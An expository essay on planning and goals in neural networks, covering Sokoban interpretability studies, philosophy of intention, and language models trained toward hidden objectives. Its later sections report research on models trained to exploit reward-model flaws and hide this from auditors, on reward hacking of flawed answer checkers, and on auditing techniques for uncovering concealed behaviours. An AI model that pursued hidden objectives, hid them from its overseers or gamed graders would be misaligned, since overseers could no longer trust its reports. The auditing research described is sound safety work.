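Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read from the network's activity the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, but it did far better than a probe that used the picture of the level. The answers for a whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

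These routes formed gradually. Several grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when an obvious route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 more rounds of computation, the routes became better predictions of the agent's later moves.

Bush and colleagues also designed 400 levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The routes were for the agent to walk in half of the levels and for it to push a box along in the other half. They edited the network's activity so that squares on the short route read as "never" and the long route read as the way to go. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random edits of about the same size.

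| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it made plans, without showing them these results. On average the agents rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They did best with the probes and less well with the edits, and they didn't discover that the network plans from both ends. Chung worked on both studies, and the first may have been in the AI models' training data. But similar models recovered at most about 19% of the findings when other systems organized their work, so memory probably doesn't explain much of the result.

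### More time to plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

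The agent also gave itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. The accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles, which is good evidence that it circles because its plan isn't ready.

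Edits were less reliable on these levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, partly because the agent tended to avoid pushes that would leave the box stuck. Counting an edit as successful if at least one safe alternative direction worked raised the rate to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked only 20.7% of the time.

### How the network builds a route

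Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of it. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the agent channels. The lower rate is probably because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

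They then traced the connections between these channels and found roughly this procedure:

1. The picture of the level produces high numbers next to boxes and targets, which are the beginnings of routes.
2. A high number for "right" on one square raises the number for "right" on the next square along. Weaker connections start a turn, so a route tends to go straight until it can't.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along the route, which fades and lets another route grow.
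4. If two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

In one large level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall, faded, and was replaced by one that worked. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network instead planned a route straight through the wall. They also used their account to improve the network, whose routes faded in large levels before they were complete. Making the relevant connections 1.2 times as strong let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares instead of 15 × 15. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks that they trained separately. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

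### Whether the plans are intentions

Suppose Nora can walk home along either of two streets, and her desires don't favor either one. She can still decide to take the street on the left, and she then has an intention. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs. Nora's intention settles which way she will go and persists, so she doesn't reconsider at every corner. It also leads her to reason about means, such as where to cross the road. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu) defends the opposite view, that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs.

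Bratman adds that intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with each other. He could want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions are meant to coordinate what a person does.

When two routes compete, the network selects one by suppressing the other. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active and similarly strong at first, but within about two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The competing routes are like desires, which can conflict, and the surviving route is more like an intention. Pushes planned for different times don't have to compete. If one box must go right from a square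 and another must later go down from it, the network keeps the second push in a separate long-term channel until the first is over.

There is good evidence that the network relies on plans it has kept. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. It is less clear whether the plans resist reconsideration. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues steered the agent into a worse plan. When they stopped, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. They suspect this happened because they had edited only one square, leaving contradictory information on the others. If so, the agent may have been returning to its original plan, which would be a kind of persistence. Even if it was reconsidering, Bratman doesn't require people to stick to a plan whatever happens.

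The plans also lead to something like reasoning about means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks plans are typically partial, and people fill in the details later. The network's plan for a box is partial because it leaves out where the agent has to walk. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it. One of the channels for the agent's movements copies the planned downward pushes, shifted up by one square, and other connections compute a route there. This is a narrow kind of means-end reasoning, since the only means the network can find are routes.

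Changing the plan changes what the agent does, which wouldn't happen if the plan were only a forecast of the agent's behavior. The edit that marked the short route "never" is harder to interpret. Walls also produce negative numbers in the plan channels, so this edit might have worked like a false belief that something was blocking the route. Edits that put in a new direction are better evidence, because they change what the agent does without closing off a route. "Intention" therefore seems a reasonable word for these states, if we don't require an agent to be able to give reasons for what it intends.

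### A preference for short routes

The penalty of 0.1 per step favors short routes, and the network usually takes them. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in the plan channels don't encode a route's length. The network normally chooses a short route because routes grow only a few squares at a time, so the short one connects a box to a target first.

They tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with all but two squares of each route filled in, it chose the longer route, which reached the target with higher numbers. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. So, at least in this level, the network's preference is closer to "whichever route is finished first" than to "the shortest route". In ordinary levels, the shortest route is nearly always the one finished first.

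This preference affects what the agent does even though no signal in the network stands for shortness. The same could be true of the goal of getting boxes onto targets.

### Looking for "boxes on targets"

The obvious place to look for a goal is a group of eight channels that mostly mark where the targets are. These channels help stop routes from growing past a target. But like the mouse's channel 55, they seem to carry information about where something is. An agent that wanted to keep boxes away from targets would need the same information. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, but editing the network with this probe had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases.

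The plan channels are a better candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these channels also record value, because targets spread positive numbers along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. A year earlier they had tentatively doubted that the network compared the values of different plans, because they couldn't find any record of those values. The later view has better support, since it is based on the network's connections. But although a high number for "right" on a square marks a push as worth making, it doesn't represent what the push is for.

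Robert Cummins discussed a similar case long before anyone could inspect a network like this. Daniel Dennett had reported a programmer's complaint about a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program stated such a rule. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways in which this could happen:

- The program might carry out an instruction to move the queen early without representing it. Cummins says that it then doesn't believe it should move the queen, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when someone pulls it.
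- It might consider its weaker pieces first and reject their moves as not aggressive enough, so that it turns to the queen too soon. The assumption that only a queen move will do is then implicit in the order of the steps.
- Good opponents might keep drawing the queen out. In that case, Cummins says, the goal is really the opponent's.

### If a goal needs its own representation

Cummins thinks a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning, and that a rule the system merely carries out is not available in this way. If the same is true of goals, the Sokoban network may not have a goal.

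Abel and Ho argue that a separate representation is useful because it lets goals be combined. They imagine a rat that knows the best path to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best path to the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averaged the two paths, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before working out a path. Nobody has found anything in the Sokoban network that could combine with a second goal in this way. Researchers could make the agent avoid certain squares by giving them negative numbers, but that would be more like adding walls than adding a goal.

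On this reading, conceptual role semantics can still assign content to many of the network's signals. One stands for a target on a certain square, and another for pushing a box right. The second gets part of its content from its motivational role, because it makes the agent push right as well as extending a route to the right. If it extended routes to the right but made the agent push left, it would be hard to say which direction it stood for.

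The network would then intend to push a box right without having any goal that the push served. This is coherent, since the network might want only to make each push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that intending to do something involves wanting to do it, in a minimal sense. But this doesn't explain why the network plans these pushes and not others.

### If a goal can be implicit in a process

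People can follow the rules for "and" without having them written down in their minds, and Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise shows that they can't turn every rule into a premise. Likewise, a goal might consist in how an agent forms and chooses plans, which fits the dispositional account of having a goal.

We risk attributing goals too freely, even to the rubber band. Cummins's chess program shows how to avoid this. If a program moved its queen out early only by accident, it wouldn't look for another way to get the queen out when something blocked it. When a wall blocks one of the Sokoban network's routes, that route fades and another grows. Both routes lead from a box to a target, just as the umbrella, the awning and the car would all keep Nora dry. This is a good reason to say that the network has a goal, and the second reading explains its plans better than the first.

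Role semantics would then determine the goal's content from the whole procedure, not from any one signal. The goal would be whatever makes the procedure a sensible way to plan, much as the meaning of "and" makes its two rules valid. Building routes from boxes to targets is sensible if the goal is to get boxes onto targets, but not if it is to get them into corners. Bush and colleagues found that the network also made plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, which is evidence against the goal being "fill exactly four targets".

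But the procedure fits equally well with the goal of covering every red square, since targets appear as red squares in the picture given to Taufeeque and colleagues' network. Researchers could try to distinguish the two goals by changing the color of the targets, but if the network then failed, that might only mean it no longer recognized them. If a goal exists only in a procedure, its content can't be more specific than what the procedure's steps can distinguish.

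Such a goal may also be inseparable from what the agent knows. The connections that extend a route to the right also encode the fact that a box pushed right moves one square right. An experimenter can devalue a rat's pellets without changing what the rat has learned about the lever, but weakening this network's connections that build routes to targets would also damage its knowledge of how boxes move.

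## A language model trained toward a hidden goal

The Sokoban network's goal is hard to change without also changing the network's knowledge. The two are easier to separate in language models, because researchers can teach a model a new fact by training it on documents and then see how the model uses it.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. People can't grade millions of answers, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the grades people would give, and use its scores to adjust the language model. A reward model is in effect a reward function that nobody wrote by hand, and it can give high scores to the wrong things. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to search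 for such flaws and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly preferred answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### From "graders like this" to doing it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws of this kind and hide that it was doing so. The model first learned from documents which features reward models favor. The researchers then trained it to include some of these features in its answers, and tested it on others that the training had never rewarded.

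Suppose the documents report that graders like answers that mention a river and answers that end with a question, but training rewards only mentions of rivers. A model that has only learned a habit will keep mentioning rivers. If it also starts ending its answers with questions, reward can't have strengthened that behavior, because training never rewarded it. The natural explanation is that the model has combined the belief that graders like questions with the goal of giving graders what they like. This is the pattern of a practical inference, and it resembles how the rats behaved in the devaluation experiments.

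In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a second model of this kind from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and released it with its training data. They report that their model pursued the objective of pleasing reward models in situations unlike those in its training, and hid this objective from automated questioning.

There are simpler explanations of such results. Training on many documents about questions might make a model more likely to write questions, whether or not graders like them. To rule this out, researchers could include just as many documents about features that graders dislike. A model that only repeats what its training documents describe would produce those features too.

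The model may instead be behaving as it has been described. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) invented a model called PRISM-4 and generated 40,000 documents about evaluations in which it had supposedly shown some odd behavior, such as flattering people. After training on these documents, but not on any example conversations, Llama 3.3 70B showed the behavior when a prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. So if documents about graders also mention that AI models exploit them, a model could do the same without caring what graders like. Researchers could leave out any mention of what models do, or add that models ignore the graders' tastes, and a model with the goal should still supply the features graders like.

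A third explanation, that the model has learned the rule "do whatever graders like", is a rival only if the rule is very narrow, because on the dispositional account, having the goal consists in being ready to go from "this would please graders" to doing it. For example, the model might copy features from the documents into its answers but be unable to do anything less direct. To test this, researchers could tell it that a grader likes whatever the previous answer lacked, so that it had to work out what to write. They could also tell it that graders no longer like questions. A model with the goal should stop asking them at once, while a model with only a habit would take longer to stop.

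Models can also differ in whether they pursue such a goal without a request. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models on coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that checked the answers. After training on some of these flaws, models from the GPT-OSS family exploited new ones more often, whether or not they were prompted to. Qwen models exploited new ones more often only when prompted to. The Qwen result looks more like a skill that carried over than a goal, since a model can get better at exploiting flaws without wanting to exploit them.

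Even if a model passes all these tests, its goal might be to please graders, to get high scores, or to do what its documents recommend. These goals usually lead to the same answers. But if a grader liked questions and a bug in its software subtracted points for them, a model that wanted to please the grader would ask questions, while one that wanted high scores would avoid them. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes another possibility, which it calls instrumental reward-seeking. A model might please its overseers now in order to accomplish something else later, and want a good score only as a means to that end. To detect this, researchers would need a situation in which a high score was still available but no longer helped with anything else.

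### Searching for a goal that someone has hidden

Marks and colleagues also ran an auditing game, in which four teams of people investigated the model. According to *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), the teams used prompts and tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. One technique from the game has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Another drops the conversation format and has the model continue plain text. Either can reveal information the model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

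These techniques help distinguish beliefs from commands, which was hard with the mouse because it used its signal only to choose where to go. If a language model uses the same information both to shape its own answers and to write someone else's lines, that information is like Nora's belief about the glass, which can also have two uses.

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behavior from documents and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An attempt counted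 as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Plain text to continue, with another model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to write, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Opening words put into the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
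| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Five tools for reading or changing a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from examples, but this doesn't show that the goals were absent from those models' internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could produce good evidence, the investigator sometimes failed to use it because it seldom called the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

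The best tool found the behavior in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents, and helped much less with the others, probably because documents put the behavior into words. A model that has read "PRISM-4 flatters people" has a piece of information it can repeat, while a model that has only practiced flattery may have little more than a tendency to flatter. Both behave like flatterers, but only the first clearly has anything like a belief about its own flattery. Neither needs to have flattery as a goal, just as a person can flatter out of nervousness.

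An auditor who finds a planted behavior can check with whoever planted it. After ordinary training, there is no one to ask, and the training may have instilled several aims at once. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* proposes a method for listing the separate things that training has encouraged. One list included more specific practical advice, longer answers, and greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts. A simpler method described the aim of the same training as engaging more with users' proposals. Training can evidently fit more than one description, as the mouse's did.

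### Choosing between five hundred outcomes

Researchers can also look for goals that nobody planted. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Since a model might favor whichever option came first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

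They then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with a variance σ² that measures how much it varies. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx – μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The better such utilities predict choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate them, the more coherent the preferences are.

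Larger models did better on this measure. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns for three outcomes are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

This shows that the models have a consistent ranking, but a ranking needn't be a set of desires. Someone who always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence from uncertain outcomes. In larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Desirability works this way in Jeffrey's decision theory, and alphabetical order wouldn't produce this pattern. The models' answers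 seem to combine how likely outcomes are with how good they are.

Larger models also rated situations partly by what they were likely to lead to. Suppose one situation has a 70% chance of leading to a good result and another has a 20% chance. If the good result is worth 10 and the alternative 0, an agent that cares only about results should value the situations at 7 and 2. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities fitted this pattern. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, so the models weren't just rating whatever came first in a story higher.

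But all of these are answers to questions about preferences, and the models never received the things they chose. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models were still only saying what they would do. The Marks experiment has an advantage here because its model actually put the features into its answers.

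Pooling answers can also hide instability. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over a concert ticket 90% of the time under one wording of the question and 30% of the time under another. The pooled figure is 60%, which suggests a mild preference for the parrot that the model doesn't show under either wording. The pooled preferences could be free of cycles even if every change of wording reversed some of the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report, however, that larger models are more consistent across variations of the same comparison. A stronger test would be whether the same preferences guided a model during a task, when nobody had asked about them.

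Some results conflict with the models' descriptions of themselves. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Its choices and its answers point to different desires, as the rats' behavior at the lever and the flap did, and possibly neither reflects anything that would guide its actions.

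Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. As with the mouse, this shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it to choose. Larger models' utilities also resembled each other more closely. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. The models could have absorbed similar values from that text, or formed similar ideas of what an assistant would say.

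### What would count as a desire

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question of whether language models have desires into whether they have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Their approach therefore relies on both internal role and behavior.

They think the answer to the first question is yes. One of their main examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could predict from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited this activity, the network produced moves that fit the edited board.

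The second question is harder because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, such as one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem. Or the different behavior might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The Marks experiment shows what evidence for the second reply could look like. A model that wants to please graders might do very different things in a poem and a computer program, but an observer who knew what graders liked in each could see that it had the same goal in both.

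The case for desires may be easier to make for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede 2026) draws three conditions from Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini's work on such agents. A desire must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, have effects, and dispose the agent to act in ways that would satisfy that content if the agent's beliefs were true. These conditions also concern both internal role and behavior. An agent whose instructions include "book the cheapest flight" might meet them literally, with that sentence in something like a desire box. But the sentence gets its meaning from English and from how the language model understands it, so the agent's desire box doesn't explain what makes the desire about flights.

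Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a looser standard, on which a system has desires if it plays enough of a cluster of roles like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever don't think that finding such states inside a network is necessary or sufficient, so their case depends more on what the system does as a whole. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also draws on evidence from outside the network. It argues that people's ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models is some evidence that the models have them, as long as having them doesn't require consciousness.

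In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the dispute by proposing that the systems people talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire for something if an interpreter can make sense of its behavior by attributing that desire to it. Interpretivism defines desire itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. The definition relies entirely on behavior, and the model in the Marks experiment easily meets it, at least for an interpreter who knows what graders like.

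In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this makes quasi-desires too easy to have. Chalmers himself says that they are easy to have, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map can have a quasi-desire to cross an apartment. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. Chalmers could reply that the term isn't supposed to distinguish a Roomba from a person. But the concept also has interpretivism's problem with ties. If pleasing graders and getting high scores make equally good sense of what a model does, the model has no more of a quasi-desire for one than for the other.

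### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers (2025) makes another proposal in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which puts much more weight on what happens inside a model. He argues that researchers should try to identify a system's attitudes and their contents, as well as its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the content is clear, it matters whether it is the network's goal or its belief about what someone else did.

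The aim is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and wants. In Chalmers's example of a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. To produce such a log, researchers would need a theory for inferring attitudes from computational facts. Chalmers thinks it would probably combine information (what causes a state) with use (what the state causes). He also thinks a tendency to do what one believes will bring about what one wants is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. The proposal therefore identifies attitudes by the internal role of states, which includes their effects on behavior.

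Current methods are better at finding concepts and beliefs than goals. When researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is what we would expect if they had changed a belief. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model kept talking about the bridge. We can't tell from this whether the model wanted to talk about the bridge, believed that it was relevant, or couldn't keep the concept out of its sentences. Another pattern appeared when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, so this pattern may mark a character trait rather than a goal.

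A thought log for the model in the Marks experiment would need separate entries for the belief that graders like questions and the goal of pleasing graders. Researchers could check these entries by editing the states they describe. If they changed the belief to be about lists instead of questions, the model should switch to writing lists and keep its other habits. If they weakened the goal, the model should stop adding any of the features it thinks graders like, but still be able to say what they are. Finding two states that behaved this way would be much better evidence of a belief and a goal than the model's answers alone. If no edit could affect one state without the other, the model would be more like the Sokoban network.

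Friedman and Duede think such work relies too much on what is inside a model. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer, for example, might accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what a person says, so a probe might not distinguish them. The difference appears when circumstances change, because acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on evidence. Friedman and Duede would therefore vary a model's instructions, tools, memory of the conversation and training, and see what it does. This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but it is less of a problem for interventions, which test what a state does, provided that researchers try them in enough different situations.

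Friedman and Duede similarly argue about intentions that keeping a second plan open doesn't mean you haven't chosen the first. A person who has decided to take the bus may still stay near the station in case the bus doesn't come. Before Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it may represent "hat" as the last word while "cat" also affects what it writes. The influence of "cat" doesn't show that Claude hasn't committed itself to "hat", though some philosophers would say it does.

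### Whose desire it is

Congdon's other objection is that a language model may only be playing a character. It can be a helpful assistant in one conversation and a villain in the next, and a single prompt can reverse what it seems to believe and want. Congdon thinks it is more accurate to say that the model predicts what such a character would say. Chalmers ties the thing that has quasi-desires to a conversation thread rather than to the model, so quasi-desires can differ between threads as desires differ between people. This answers the objection only in part, because a prompt can also change the character halfway through a thread.

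AuditBench raises this problem because its models are playing PRISM-4. If one of them promotes a certain country's interests only when it has been told that it is PRISM-4, the loyalty might belong to the character and not to the network. But a desire can be brief or appear only in some situations. Sue did want the 49ers to win, although she stopped wanting it as soon as they were losing. It matters more whether the system, while playing the part, looks for means to the character's ends or only for things the character would say.

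A model can talk like a character without pursuing the character's goal. Suppose a model playing a villain can make a threatening speech that would achieve nothing, or use a tool to fill in a form that would achieve the villain's aim. If it only makes speeches, it doesn't seem to have the villain's goal. If it fills in the form, and tries another form when the first is rejected, it is doing what an agent with that goal would do. If it keeps finding new means whenever the old ones fail, a conceptual role theorist has little reason to deny that it has the goal for as long as it plays the part, even if it is imitating a competent villain.
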